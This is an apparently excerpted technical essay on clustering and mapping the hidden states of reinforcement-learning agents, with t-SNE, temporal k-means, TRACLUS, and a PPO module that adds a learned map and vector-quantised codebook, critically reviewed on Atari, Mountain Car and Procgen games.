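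Snoeck, Bergam and Verma (2025) represented data as a network that links each point to its neighbours. Their paper, *Compressibility Barriers to Neighborhood-Preserving Data Visualization*, proves that for the overwhelming majority of such networks, the number of dimensions needed to keep neighbours close and others apart grows with the logarithm of the number of points. Two dimensions are therefore too few once there are enough points, and some errors are unavoidable. Simple paths are an exception, and an agent's recording consists largely of paths, so its states may be easier to map than a typical network.

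In practice the errors can be large. *Exploring Urban Land Use Patterns by Pattern Mining and Unsupervised Learning* (2026) compared 54 UMAP maps of 100 cities with the original data. After correction for chance, the overlap between each city's ten nearest neighbours on the map and in the data was only 52% to 60%.

### The 2016 procedure

The Atari work of Zahavy and colleagues set the pattern for post hoc analysis. They used PCA to reduce the 512 features of each of their 120,000 states to 50, then used a faster, approximate version of t-SNE to reduce those to two dimensions. For the same kind of data, Baram, Zahavy and Mannor (2016) report t-SNE settings of perplexity 30 and 3,000 iterations in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Discovers Internal Models*.

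Zahavy and colleagues then explored the map with a viewer they had built, which could colour the points by value estimate, time or the hand-made game features. Clicking on a point opened the game picture and a second image of the pixels that most affected the value estimate, and buttons moved forwards and backwards through the episode. The researchers outlined the clusters by eye.

A perplexity of 30 is low for 120,000 states when consecutive frames are nearly identical. Many of a state's 30 neighbours may come from the same second or two of play, so an isolated group of points on the map could be just one stretch of an episode. Colouring the points by episode would show whether this is the case.

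The researchers also drew the agent's moves as arrows on a three-dimensional t-SNE map. In *The specious art of single-cell genomics* (2023), Chari and Pachter warn about similar arrows in biology, where researchers infer a cell's development from its neighbours on a map and can get the direction wrong. An agent's states are recorded in order, so its arrows connect the right points, but their lengths mean little because t-SNE may have widened the gaps they cross.

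### K-means for trajectories

To automate the analysis, Zahavy and colleagues clustered states by their two t-SNE coordinates and the DQN's value estimate. They scaled all three to the same variance, so value accounts for a third of the average squared distance between states. Any difference in value between the clusters is therefore partly a result of using value to form them. They had also tried clustering the activations without t-SNE, but they found that the version with t-SNE was fast and gave good results.

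Ordinary k-means works poorly on such data because it ignores the order of the states. A state near the border between two clusters can be assigned to the wrong one for a single step, so the agent appears to leave a cluster and immediately return. According to *Visualizing Dynamics* (Ben Zrihem, Zahavy and Mannor, 2016), clusters that ignore time produce models with too many kinds of transition, which are hard to analyse and do not fit the data.

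Their variant compares a whole window of time with each centre. It assigns the state at time t to the centre μ_i that minimises

Σ ‖x_j − μ_i‖², for j from t − w to t + w

where all the states come from the same episode. Suppose there is one feature, the centres are at 0 and 10, and five successive states have the values 2, 3, 6, 3 and 2. Ordinary k-means assigns the 6 to the centre at 10 and the rest to the centre at 0. With w = 1, the window around the 6 contains 3, 6 and 3. Its total squared distance is 9 + 36 + 9 = 54 from the centre at 0 and 49 + 16 + 49 = 114 from the centre at 10, so all five states stay together.

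The sum is smallest for the centre nearest to the window's average, here 4, so the variant amounts to smoothing each trajectory with a moving average before assigning its states to clusters. This also smooths away real events that last only a step or two. Ben Zrihem and colleagues used 20 clusters and w = 2, a window of five states, while Zahavy and colleagues tried values of w from 1 to 7, or windows of up to 15 states. Baram and colleagues found that small windows gave more compact clusters, but the agent stayed in each for less time. The method lengthens stays in a cluster, so long stays are weak evidence that the agent works in long phases.

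Baram and colleagues also describe a version that penalizes assignments that would make the transitions between clusters less predictable. This produces simpler models but makes the agent's behaviour look more orderly.

### A second case: Mountain Car

Remman and Lekkas clustered pieces of trajectories instead of single states. Their agent drives a car in a valley and must reach the top of the right-hand hill. The engine is often too weak to climb it directly, so the car may first have to go up the left-hand hill to gain energy. They changed the reward to −1 per step and 100 at the goal, so that a higher return always means a faster finish.

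The policy was trained for 100,000 steps with Soft Actor-Critic, a method for continuous actions, and the best version saved during training was kept. This version was then run from 100 starting states on a grid of positions and velocities, always using its average action, and the 64 features of its second-to-last layer were recorded.

Remman and Lekkas used PCA only to choose the number of dimensions. The first 13 components explained about 99.9% of the variance, a threshold they had chosen by trial and error, so they used PaCMAP to reduce the features to 13 dimensions. To set PaCMAP's number of neighbours, they tried many values in two-dimensional maps and picked the value that separated the data most clearly while keeping the trajectories orderly.

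The clustering algorithm, TRACLUS, first cuts each trajectory into straight segments wherever its course changes sharply. It then groups the segments by a distance that combines how far apart they are sideways and lengthwise with the angle between them. A segment with enough neighbours within a set distance becomes the core of a cluster, and its neighbours join it. The rest count as noise. Here, that left many segments without a cluster, so Remman and Lekkas added a step that assigns each one to the cluster with the closest segments and repeats until nothing changes.

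Clustering the 64 original features gave 17 clusters, and clustering the 13 reduced dimensions gave 42. Since the car's state consists of only a position and a velocity, the researchers could plot both sets of clusters on a plane. Several of the 17 clusters mixed different behaviours. One included states where the car was moving right and accelerating right, moving right and accelerating left, and moving left and accelerating left. The 42 clusters divided the plane more finely and kept many of the borders between the 17.

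The researchers then looked at the region where the car has just about enough energy for a direct climb. Two episodes began in a cluster in which the car accelerates right, apparently to go straight for the goal. In one, the car soon turned back to the left. The researchers guessed that it would have done better to go left at once, and tested this from position −0.35 with velocity 0.028. Forcing the car to accelerate left for the first step raised the return from 17 to 22, so it arrived five steps sooner.

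Another cluster contained states in which the agent switches its direction of acceleration. In one episode from this cluster, the agent went directly to the goal, but the switch seemed to waste time. With the agent starting at rest from position −0.7, the researchers forced its first three actions to the right, and the return rose from 37 to 41, a gain of four steps.

Each improvement comes from a single starting state, and the researchers chose the new actions by hand. They did not retrain the policy or test the same change across the whole cluster. They also acknowledge that someone who knows Mountain Car could have found the weaknesses just by watching the agent.

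The comparison between 17 and 42 clusters is weaker evidence for the reduction step, because more clusters are not necessarily better. A method that artificially splits continuous data would also produce more of them, and choosing the setting with the clearest visual separation makes such splitting more likely. Remman and Lekkas counted mixed behaviour against the 17 clusters, but when one of the 42 clusters still seemed to mix behaviours, they attributed this to poor play in that region. Their two repairs support that explanation for particular episodes, but a fair comparison would need a measure of mixing chosen in advance and applied to both results.

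### Where to cluster

Clustering in the full feature space is the safest way to start, because it adds no distortion and preserves the link between distances and the outputs of a linear head. Computing time is rarely an obstacle now. With 20 centres, one pass of k-means over 120,000 states and 512 features takes about 1.2 billion multiplications, which a laptop can do in seconds. The main drawback is noise. If many features vary for reasons unrelated to the task, all distances become similar, as with the 10 and 10.4 above, and the groups may be hard to find.

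Reducing the features to a moderate number of dimensions removes some of that noise. PCA is the easiest method to defend because the researcher can report exactly how much variance it discards. Even a small loss of variance can change the clusters, however. In the study of 100 cities, keeping the PCA components that held 95% of the variance barely changed the ranking of distances, but the new clusters matched the original ones with a score of only 0.84, where 1 means identical clusters and 0 means chance agreement.

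Rare events need an even stricter threshold. Suppose 50 of 25,600 states show accidents and lie 10 units from all the others along a direction of their own, and the total variance is 100. That direction carries about 0.2% of the variance, so a rule that keeps 99% may discard it. Keeping 99.9% would preserve it, because at most 0.1% can be discarded.

UMAP or PaCMAP can also reduce the features to between 5 and 13 dimensions. De Bodt and colleagues consider clustering after reduction to 5 to 10 dimensions promising, but want it tested further. However, when *Out-of-Distribution Detection via Channelwise Feature Aggregation in Neural Network-Based Receivers* (2025) clustered the hidden features of a neural network for radio reception, clustering after UMAP gave 1,176 clusters with no clear physical meaning. Clustering without UMAP gave 139 that were easier to interpret, although they covered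 fewer of the samples (19,000 instead of 24,000). The paper suggests that UMAP may have split continuous regions.

Clustering on the two-dimensional map is the most convenient option, since every cluster is visible as an island, but errors in the map become cluster borders. De Bodt and colleagues advise against clustering this way. For most agents, a reasonable default is to cluster the full features, or a PCA reduction that keeps at least 99.9% of the variance, and colour a t-SNE or UMAP map by the resulting labels. If the labels don't match the islands, for instance because one cluster is spread over three of them, the researcher can measure the distances between those three sets of states in the original features.

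## Clustering online while the agent trains

Standard t-SNE maps only the states a researcher has recorded. A new recording needs a new map, and the researcher has to match its clusters to the old ones. Zhang and colleagues give a PPO agent a module that learns a formula for the map while the agent learns to play. After training, the formula stays fixed and immediately gives any new state a position and a cluster number.

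### One state's path through the network

In an ordinary PPO agent, the features go straight from the encoder to the head. The module adds a side branch, the FDR network, which uses a layer of 128 units followed by a layer of 2 to turn the features into a point on a plane. The codebook holds eight centres on the same plane, numbered 0 to 7, and the number of the centre nearest the point is the state's code. The program adds this code to every feature and passes the result to the head.

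For example, suppose a state has three features, (0.2, 1.5, 0), and the FDR network places it at (0.8, −1.2). Centre 3 is at (1, −1) and centre 5 is at (−2, 0), so the squared distances are 0.08 and 9.28. If no other centre is closer, the code is 3 and the head receives (3.2, 4.5, 3).

The branch is small. The usual Procgen encoder produces 256 features, so the FDR network has about 33,000 weights, and the codebook adds 16 numbers.

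Adding the code to the features is a rather crude way to inform the head. If the head is linear, the score of action a for a state with features h and code k is

score(a) = w_a · h + k × (sum of the weights in w_a) + b_a

The code therefore shifts each action's score in proportion to k. Code 6 shifts it twice as far as code 3, although the numbering of the clusters is arbitrary. The head cannot use the code to make jumping more likely only in clusters 2 and 5, as it could with a separate yes-or-no input for each cluster. It can learn to ignore the code, because if every action's weights have the same sum, the code shifts all the scores equally and the action probabilities stay the same.

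The code also weakens the link between similar features and similar behaviour. When two nearly identical states fall on either side of the border between clusters 0 and 7, the head receives inputs that differ by 7 in each of 256 entries, a distance of 112. The bound on differences in the head's output is unchanged only for states with the same code. Because the code can influence the policy, and through it what the encoder learns, the module may help create the clusters it finds.

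### Vector quantisation, and the one term the module keeps

Vector quantisation replaces each vector with the nearest of a small set of centres, called a codebook. Van den Oord, Vinyals and Kavukcuoglu (2017), in *Neural Discrete Representation Learning*, built this step into a neural network called the VQ-VAE. Its encoder turns an image or a sound into vectors, the quantisation step replaces each vector with its nearest centre, and a decoder rebuilds the input from those centres.

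Codes learned in this way can match human categories. Van den Oord and colleagues trained a VQ-VAE with 128 codes on raw speech without labels, then assigned each code to the phoneme it most often accompanied. This mapping gave the correct phoneme, out of 41, 49.3% of the time, compared with 7.2% for random codes.

The VQ-VAE has a loss with three terms:

L = reconstruction loss + ‖sg[z] − e‖² + β × ‖z − sg[e]‖²

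Here z is the encoder's output, e is the nearest centre, and sg is the stop-gradient, which lets a loss use a value but prevents training from changing whatever produced it. The last two terms measure the same distance, but the middle term moves the centre towards the output, while the last term, the commitment loss, moves the output towards the centre. Van den Oord and colleagues added the commitment loss because the encoder's outputs can grow without limit if the centres train more slowly than the encoder. They set β to 0.25 and found little difference for values between 0.1 and 2.

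Zhang and colleagues keep only the middle term:

L_VQ = ‖sg[z] − e‖²

where z is now the state's point on the plane. The module has no decoder, so there is nothing to reconstruct. The commitment loss would pull the points of each cluster together and make the clusters look tighter than the features justify. It would also compete with the loss that arranges the map. Without it the centres follow the points and the points do not follow the centres. The price is that nothing holds the points back if the centres are slow.

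Choosing the nearest centre has no useful gradient. The VQ-VAE avoids this problem by copying the gradient from the decoder's input to the encoder's output. In the agent, the code is a whole number added to the features, so the PPO loss cannot train the centres or the FDR network through it. The clustering losses must train both.

### Arranging the map

The FDR network learns from pairs of states. For each pair in a training batch, the program computes one similarity from the features h and another from the points z, using the curve of Student's t-distribution with 20 degrees of freedom:

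p_ij ∝ (1 + ‖h_i − h_j‖² / 20)^(−10.5)

q_ij ∝ (1 + ‖z_i − z_j‖² / 20)^(−10.5)

The sign ∝ means "proportional to", and the program divides the similarities by their sum. The FDR loss measures the mismatch between the two sets and is zero only if every q_ij equals its p_ij.

Before the division, the similarity is about 0.6 for two states at a distance of 1, about 0.02 at a distance of 3, and less than a hundred-millionth at a distance of 10. The similarity is therefore practically the same for all distant pairs, so the loss hardly reflects how far apart they are. As with t-SNE, the map shows which states are neighbours more reliably than it shows the distance between two remote groups.

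Unlike t-SNE, the FDR network uses the same curve on the map as among the features, so it lacks t-SNE's built-in stretching of moderate distances. It also has no separate σ_i for each state, so the map can keep some of the information about density that t-SNE discards. The drawback is that the FDR similarities change if training doubles every feature, while the t-SNE similarities stay the same because each σ_i doubles too.

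With the Procgen settings of Cobbe and colleagues, for example, the agent plays 64 copies of the game for 256 steps each, which produces 16,384 states. The program divides these into eight batches of 2,048, each containing about 2.1 million pairs of states. It goes through all the states three times before the agent resumes playing, so a run of 25 million steps has about 36,600 updates.

### The total loss and the control factor

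The clustering losses join the PPO loss with fixed weights and a control factor c:

L = L_PPO + c × (500 × L_FDR + 1 × L_VQ)

The control factor is the agent's recent average score divided by the top score for the game. For the easy setting, Cobbe and colleagues list top scores of 10 for CoinRun, Jumper and Ninja, and 32.4 for FruitBot. A Ninja agent that averages 4 has a factor of 0.4, so the effective weights are 200 and 0.4. When its average reaches 9, the weights rise to 450 and 0.9.

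In their slides, Zhang and colleagues explain that the factor limits interference early on and strengthens the clustering as the agent learns. This makes sense, because the features of an agent that cannot play yet are of little use for grouping states. But a score is only a rough sign of learning. Cobbe and colleagues also trained agents with the picture masked out, and these still averaged 5 in CoinRun and 3.5 in Ninja. The factor in CoinRun can thus reach 0.5 before the agent has learned anything from what it sees. In FruitBot the masked agent averaged −1.5, and a score below zero could make the factor negative, which would train the FDR network to make the map worse. A reimplementation can avoid this by setting negative factors to zero.

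The optimiser reduces the effect of these weights. Zhang and colleagues built their code on OpenAI's Procgen training program, and the benchmark's settings use Adam, which divides each parameter's step by the recent size of its gradients. If only one loss trains a parameter, multiplying that loss by 500 changes almost nothing. The centres learn only from L_VQ, and the FDR network learns only from L_FDR because the stop-gradient blocks gradients from L_VQ. So the weights and the control factor can matter much only in the encoder, where the FDR loss could compete with PPO.

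### The codebook update as a k-means step

Suppose n points in a batch are nearest to centre e, and their average is m. The gradient of their summed squared distances with respect to e is −2n(m − e). A plain gradient step of size η therefore moves the centre to

e_new = e + 2ηn × (m − e)

K-means would move the centre all the way to m. The gradient step covers a fraction 2ηn of the distance.

Take points at 1, 2 and 3, a centre at 0 and a step size of 0.1. The average is 2 and the fraction is 2 × 0.1 × 3 = 0.6, so the centre moves to 1.2. If the same three points come up again, it moves to 1.68 and then to 1.87. Larger steps behave differently:

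| Step size | Fraction of the distance | Centre after one, two and three steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.6 | 1.2, 1.68, 1.87 |
| 1/6 | 1 | 2, 2, 2 |
| 0.2 | 1.2 | 2.4, 1.92, 2.02 |
| 0.4 | 2.4 | 4.8, −1.92, 7.49 |

The centre overshoots when 2ηn is more than 1. It still settles if 2ηn is below 2, but above 2 each step takes it further away. Because 2ηn grows with n, a step size that suits a small cluster can be too large for a big one. With the benchmark's learning rate of 0.0005 and a summed loss, a centre would overshoot once it had more than 1,000 of the 2,048 states in a batch. If the program averages the loss over the batch instead, overshooting is impossible at this rate, but a centre with 256 states would cover only about 0.0125% of the distance per update.

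Zhang and colleagues present the equivalence with online k-means as a theorem. It holds for the direction of the step and for the point where the centre stops, which is the average of its points. It does not describe Adam's steps, because when the gradient keeps the same sign, Adam moves each coordinate by roughly the learning rate, however far away the average is. A centre 2 units from that average along one axis would need about 4,000 updates to reach it, or 11% of the training run.

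Another way to update the centres avoids the choice of step size. In an appendix, van den Oord and colleagues describe keeping a running count and a running sum of the points assigned to each centre, and setting the centre to the sum divided by the count. At each batch, the new total is 99% of the old total plus 1% of the batch's total. If the centre in the example starts with a count of 3 and a sum of 0, the batch leaves the count at 3 and raises the sum to 0.06, so the centre moves to 0.02. The centre always stays within the range of its starting position and the points it has received. *Transformer VQ-VAE for Unsupervised Unit Discovery and Speech Synthesis* (2020) points out that this update also works the same way whichever optimiser trains the rest of the network. I would use it by default in a new implementation meant to stay close to k-means.

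Ordinary k-means has the advantage of working on fixed data. Whichever update the module uses, its data keeps changing during training, because the encoder and the FDR network change and so do the situations the agent gets into. The centres therefore have to keep adjusting until training ends.

### Centres that never win a point

A centre with no points has n = 0, so it doesn't move. If the example had a second centre at 10, all three points would be closer to the first centre, which would gradually move to 2. The second would stay at 10 permanently, and the researcher would get one cluster instead of the two they asked for. When this happens to a large part of a codebook, it is called codebook collapse.

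A centre can also lose points it once had. Lu, Koyun and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Stationarity*, trace the problem to drift in the encoder. An update based on one batch changes the encoder's output for every input, including those outside the batch. The points for those inputs may move closer to another centre before their own centre is updated, and that centre may never be the nearest to any point again. Larger batches should help because they update more centres at a time, and Lu and colleagues confirmed this in experiments with images of faces.

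Good starting positions do not by themselves keep the centres in use. *Enhancing Vector Quantization with Distributional Matching* (2025) found in synthetic experiments that both gradient updates and moving averages depend heavily on where the centres start, and that collapse is mild only if the centres start out distributed much like the features. But in an experiment reported in *NSVQ* (2026), k-means placed the centres on the outputs of a fully trained encoder, and the share of centres in use still fell steadily as the encoder continued to drift during training with quantisation.

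An agent's codebook is less prone to dead centres than those of image models, which often have hundreds of centres in many dimensions. With only eight centres on a plane and 2,048 states per batch, a centre is unlikely to be left without points. But the agent's experience changes during training, as well as its encoder. Early in training, a Ninja agent seldom gets near the mushroom, so a centre that starts in that part of the map could go a long time without any points. A centre for falling off the first ledge could lose all its points once the agent stops falling. Zhang and colleagues have published videos of all eight clusters for their Ninja agent, so no centre was dead in that run, though another seed might produce dead centres.

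The easiest check is to count the states assigned to each code throughout training. The effective number of clusters, which is the exponential of the entropy of their shares, summarises these counts. It is 8 if all eight clusters are equally large. If one cluster has 93% of the states and the other seven have 1% each, it is about 1.5, even though no centre is dead.

*Is Hierarchical Quantization Essential for Optimal Reconstruction?* (2026) revives dead centres by counting how often each centre is chosen over the last ten batches and moving those below a threshold to an average of recent encoder outputs. For an agent, the threshold has to be low. If accidents make up 0.2% of the states, a real accident cluster receives about four states per batch, and too high a threshold would remove it. Resetting a centre also changes what its number refers to, so code 5 is a different cluster after the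 reset.

### What zero loss would guarantee

Zhang and colleagues also give a theorem about the map, but its claim is too strong. They state that if the FDR loss is zero, the map is an isometry up to scale, meaning that every distance on the map is the same multiple of the corresponding distance among the features.

At zero loss every p_ij equals its q_ij. Undoing the power of −10.5 on both sides shows that 1 + ‖z_i − z_j‖²/20 must be a fixed multiple c of 1 + ‖h_i − h_j‖²/20. (This c is unrelated to the control factor.) Rearranging gives

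‖z_i − z_j‖² = c × ‖h_i − h_j‖² + 20 × (c − 1)

The squared distances are related by a scale and an offset. Since c is positive, the distances stay in the same order and each state keeps its nearest neighbour, but the ratios between distances generally change. The offset is zero only when c is 1, in which case the map is an exact copy.

For example, suppose two states are 1 apart and a third is 3 from both. The squared distances are 1 and 9. With c = 0.96 the offset is −0.8, so the squared distances on the map are 0.16 and 7.84. The pair is now 0.4 apart, and the third state is 2.8 from both. The ratio of the longer distance to the shorter has grown from three to seven, but the loss is zero, as it would be for an exact copy of the triangle.

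The gap on a map can even come from features that are barely separated. If the pair is 4.7 apart and the third state is 6.2 from both (squared distances of 22 and 38), then c = 0.5 gives distances of 1 and 3 on the map. This resembles the flaw that Bergam and colleagues proved for t-SNE, although here the offset and the scale are linked. A silhouette score computed on the FDR map therefore can't replace one computed on the features.

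The loss usually cannot reach zero. Three points on a plane can all be equally far from one another, but four cannot. In the ideal grid world of Zhou and colleagues, the features for the four actions sat at the corners of a tetrahedron, all equally far apart, so a flat map has to distort the distances between them. If the map places the four groups in a square, those at opposite corners are 1.4 times as far apart as those next to each other, and a reader might wrongly conclude that some actions are more closely related than others.

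Once the loss is above zero, the theorem gives no guarantee, even about the order of distances, so it is more useful to measure how well a particular map does. One can take a few thousand states, find each state's ten nearest neighbours in feature space and on the map, and report how many are the same. The rank correlation between the two sets of distances shows whether the map also preserves the larger layout.

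### The comparison with t-SNE

To test stability, Zhang and colleagues plotted states with t-SNE and with the FDR network, then repeated the plots with half as many states and with a different random seed. The t-SNE maps changed and tended to fragment. The FDR maps showed well-separated clusters that stayed in place.

This result was inevitable because the FDR network is a fixed function after training, so a state's position depends only on its own features. Removing half of the states leaves the remaining points where they were, and a new seed for the plot changes only which states are sampled. By contrast, t-SNE places all the points together, so each position depends on the other states and on the starting arrangement. An FDR network with random, untrained weights would pass the same test, and so would a PCA map whose directions were fixed beforehand.

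The stability is still useful because a researcher can use the same eight labels for recordings of an agent made days apart, or follow an episode across the map as it happens. Neither is straightforward with t-SNE. But the comparison is not evidence that the clusters are real or that the map is accurate, because a fixed map can repeat the same errors every time.

A more demanding test would be to train the agent again from another seed and check whether the same states are grouped together. The code numbers would differ, and the new map might be rotated or rearranged, so the comparison has to use only which states share a group. The two agents might also have learned different policies, which would justify some disagreement between the groupings. Training a second FDR network and codebook on the recorded features of one finished agent would keep the policy fixed, so this disagreement could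 be separated from any caused by the clustering itself.

### Effect on scores and cost

The module would be of limited use if it made the agent play worse, because the clusters would then describe a weaker agent. Zhang and colleagues compared the agent's learning curves with those of ordinary PPO in the four games, using three seeds at the easy setting, and found comparable scores. Using 4 or 12 centres instead of 8 did not lower the scores either.

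The agents trained on an unlimited supply of levels, according to the commands in Zhang and colleagues' code repository. They therefore had little opportunity to memorise particular levels, and the curves reflect play on mostly new levels. The results are limited to the easy setting, though, so they don't show how the module would affect an agent on the hard levels.

Three seeds are enough to detect a large loss of performance but not a small one. If scores vary between seeds with a standard deviation of 1 point for both methods, a standard t-test on three runs each needs a difference of about 2.3 points to reach the usual 5% threshold, which is large on a scale that ends at 10. The curves support the claim that the module does no serious damage to performance in these games, but they don't rule out a modest loss or gain.

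We also can't tell from similar scores what the head does with the code. The head may have learned to cancel out the code's effect, or it may use the code for distinctions that ordinary PPO makes from the features alone.

A training run took about six hours on one V100, a data-centre graphics card from 2017. Cobbe and colleagues put ordinary PPO at roughly three GPU-hours for the same number of steps, but they used their own implementation and hardware, so the difference doesn't show that the module doubles the training time. The extra layers are tiny, and a graphics card can compare 2.1 million pairs per batch quickly. Timing PPO with and without the module on the same machine would show how much time the module adds.

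The repository includes trained agents for Ninja, FruitBot and Jumper, each from a single seed. It has none for CoinRun, so repeating the CoinRun plots requires training an agent first. Comparing clusters across seeds also requires new training runs in every game, and each run takes about six hours on similar hardware.

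## Working out what each cluster means

After training, every state has a code from 0 to 7, but someone has to look at the states behind each code to work out what it means in the game. Zhang and colleagues did this by hand for Ninja, Jumper and FruitBot. Their tools suit an analyst who first averages the pictures, then looks at single states, then watches short clips, and only then writes a description.

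### From mean image to description

A mean image is the pixel-by-pixel average of all the pictures in a cluster. Whatever stays in the same place on the screen remains visible, and everything else fades. The mean image of Ninja's cluster 7 shows the wall and platform at the far right, so an analyst can tell that the cluster comes from the end of the level.

Averaging also hides features that appear in only a small share of the pictures. Suppose a bomb is 150 brightness levels darker than the background, on a scale of 0 to 255. If it appears at a given spot in 5% of the pictures, it darkens the mean image there by only 7.5 levels. In Jumper, a radar in the corner of the screen points towards the carrot. Zhang and colleagues describe Jumper's cluster 5 as approaching a carrot above or to the left, but they describe the radar in its mean image as pointing up.

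FruitBot's clusters are even harder to interpret because the backgrounds vary and the robot moves left and right along the bottom of the screen. The mean images are so blurred that Zhang and colleagues advise readers to zoom in to make out the walls and the robot. Subtracting the mean image of all states from each cluster's mean can help a little because it removes what the clusters share.

Looking at single states recovers the detail. Zhang and colleagues built an interactive map in which hovering over a dot shows the game image for that state, and zooming in reveals smaller groups within a cluster. In one such group from Ninja, three images of quite different scenes all show the character standing at the edge of a ledge.

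An analyst who hovers over points in the plot chooses which states to see, and may stop after a few pictures that fit one interpretation. If a tenth of a cluster's states mean something else, a random sample of six pictures will miss all of them 53% of the time, and a sample of 30 will miss them 4% of the time. It is better to draw about 30 pictures at random from different episodes, then add some from near the cluster's borders, where the assignments are least certain.

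A still picture cannot show whether a figure in mid-air is rising or falling, so the analyst also needs clips. Zhang and colleagues cut episodes into clips wherever the code changed and sorted the clips by cluster. Clips of only two frames are hard to watch and tempting to leave out, but omitting them makes the agent's behaviour in a cluster look more purposeful than it is.

The written description has to cover thousands of states in a sentence, and it usually adds something that is not in the pictures. For example, "prepares to jump to a higher ledge" is a prediction, so an analyst can check it by counting how often such a jump follows within ten steps and comparing that with the rate for all states. If the rate is 70% for all states, 75% in this cluster is weak support for the label.

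### The clusters in three games

The table condenses the descriptions by Zhang and colleagues. Each game has its own numbering, so entries in the same row are unrelated.

| Code | Ninja | Jumper | FruitBot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Crosses the first platform, then jumps high to a higher ledge | Jumps up from the bottom left; moves left at the top right | Approaches a wall on the left |
| 1 | Makes small jumps in mid-level | Touches a carrot to the left or upper left | Approaches a wall on the right |
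| 2 | Walks from the left edge to where cluster 0 begins; or, with no higher ledge ahead, crosses the first platform and prepares to jump | Moves around the top | Is on the left, far from the wall |
| 3 | Walks on a ledge and prepares to jump to a higher one | Approaches a carrot to the upper right | Approaches from the right, still some way off |
| 4 | Has jumped high and lost sight of the ledge below | Touches a carrot below | Passes a gap in the middle or on the left; inserts the key at the end |
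| 5 | Walks on a ledge and prepares to jump to one at the same height or lower | Approaches a carrot above or to the left | Approaches a wall in the middle |
| 6 | Jumps high with the ledge below in view | Touches a carrot to the right | Passes a gap on the right; or is on the right, far from the wall |
| 7 | Moves to the right-hand edge and touches the mushroom | Moves around the bottom right | Approaches from the left, still some way off |

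Ninja's clusters roughly follow the course of a level. The agent starts in cluster 2, crosses the ledges in the middle clusters and finishes in cluster 7. The contrast between clusters 3 and 5 is the most informative because it separates states where the agent is about to jump up from states where it is about to jump across or down. Clusters 4 and 6 both contain high jumps and differ only in whether the ledge below is still on the screen. This difference may matter for the landing, or it may just reflect how high the figure is.

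Cluster 2 covers two behaviours. In some clips, the agent walks to the spot where cluster 0 begins. In others, there is no higher ledge ahead, and the agent crosses the first platform and prepares to jump to the next ledge. Both happen close to the left-hand wall, and the mean image shows that wall and the first platform, so "at the start of the level" would be a simpler description of the cluster than either behaviour. The clips without a higher ledge also resemble cluster 5, where the agent prepares for the same kind of jump later in the level. If behaviour alone determined the clusters, these states would probably be in the same one.

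Jumper's clusters follow the radar. The radar's pointer shows the carrot's direction, and a bar underneath shortens as the bunny approaches. In clusters 1, 3, 4, 5 and 6 the carrot is close, and the clusters differ mainly in its direction. The other three cover movement through the cave.

The radar also makes Jumper's labels ambiguous. The bunny is always at the centre of the screen, so its position in the picture doesn't show whether it is at the bottom right of the level. In the mean image of cluster 7, the radar points up or to the upper left and the carrot is far away, as one would expect if the bunny were at the bottom right. "At the bottom right" and "carrot far away to the upper left" may therefore describe mostly the same states. Similarly, "touches a carrot below" could instead be "the radar points down and the bar is short". An experiment, such as erasing the carrot from the picture,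 is needed to choose between them.

In FruitBot, Zhang and colleagues conclude that the clusters depend on the robot's position on the screen and relative to walls and gaps. None of the eight descriptions mentions fruit, although fruit brings rewards throughout the level. The agent may still respond to fruit, because eight clusters on a plane capture only the largest differences among the features, and fruit may account for smaller differences within each cluster. The descriptions are therefore a poor guide to what the policy ignores.

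### Choosing the number of clusters

Zhang and colleagues chose the number of centres so that each cluster would have a single meaning. To show the effect of this choice, they also trained Jumper agents with 4 and 12 centres.

With four centres, Zhang and colleagues needed 11 descriptions to cover the clusters. Cluster 0 alone included touching a carrot to the upper left, to the right or to the bottom right, as well as moving around the left or lower left of the scene. With 12 centres, the clusters became so fragmented that the researchers struggled to describe them coherently. They don't list descriptions for the 12, so readers can't check this. The clusters looked clearly separated on the map with either number, so visual separation doesn't help in choosing the number of centres.

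Eight centres do not fully meet the standard either. Ninja's cluster 2, Jumper's cluster 0 and FruitBot's cluster 6 each combine two situations. FruitBot's clusters 2 and 7 are near-duplicates, since both contain states on the left at some distance from the wall. Eight is a reasonable compromise for display, but it does not measure how many skills the agent has.

An analyst who tries ten different cluster counts and reports the most readable result will get some of that readability by luck. A study that then asks people whether the clusters are readable is partly testing the analyst's selection. The analyst can address this by choosing the count and writing the descriptions using one set of levels, testing them on another, and reporting the rejected counts.

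In the Jumper comparison, the codebook is trained along with the agent, so the agents with 4, 8 and 12 centres may also differ in their policies and features. Running k-means on one agent's recorded features with every number of centres from 2 to 20 would isolate the effect of that number, and would take far less time than training new agents.

An analyst can still influence the clusters when a formal rule sets their number. In *Behaviour Discovery and Attribution for Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Rishav, Nath and colleagues (2025) trained a VQ-VAE on sequences of states and actions and linked its codes in a network. The strength of each link depended on how often one code followed the other and on the distance between them, and a setting, λ, controlled how much distance counted. They then divided the network into groups of codes, taking the number of groups from the largest gap between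 successive eigenvalues of a matrix built from the links. (Very small eigenvalues indicate parts of a network with few connections between them.) This rule gives one answer for each λ, but Rishav and colleagues tuned λ to get clusters that people could interpret.

Even so, the labels were not very distinctive. Five of the 12 clusters for a small grid world were labeled as some kind of exploration, and three of the ten for Seaquest had the same label, "exploration variety". Rishav and colleagues attribute this to their data, which came from partly trained agents that still explored a lot. They also found one grid-world cluster hard to verify by eye, although they labeled it "stuck at an obstacle or wall".

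To rely less on taste, the analyst can add clusters until doing so no longer improves how well the cluster labels predict the agent's next twenty actions in new levels. Clusters that are easy to read still need this test. *Automating SKILL.md Generation for Computer-Using Agents via Interaction Trajectory Mining* (2026) sorted computer users' clicks, scrolls and typing into eight readable clusters, but the main model trained with them did not predict a single sequence of skills exactly. The paper notes that the training setup may be at fault.

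### What 15 evaluators thought

Zhang and colleagues also hired 15 people to judge the clusters, paying each $15 for about an hour. Each person evaluated two of the three games, so every game had ten evaluators. They watched clips sorted by cluster and rated two statements after each cluster, then a final statement after seeing all the clusters in a game. The scale ran from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The table gives the mean ratings, with standard errors in brackets.

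| Statement, in short | Jumper | FruitBot | Ninja |
|---|---|---|---|
| The clips in a cluster consistently show the same skill | 4.24 (0.15) | 4.10 (0.11) | 4.30 (0.15) |
| The clips match the description | 4.36 (0.16) | 4.16 (0.11) | 4.20 (0.17) |
| The skills help in understanding the game and the AI's decisions | 4.50 (0.22) | 4.10 (0.18) | 4.20 (0.20) |

All nine mean ratings are above 4 ("agree"). Zhang and colleagues suggest that FruitBot scored slightly lower because its descriptions require subjective judgements, such as whether a wall is near or far. That is plausible, but the difference may be due to chance. Jumper's mean rating on whether the skills help is 0.40 higher than FruitBot's, and the standard error of that difference is about 0.28 if the two sets of ratings are independent.

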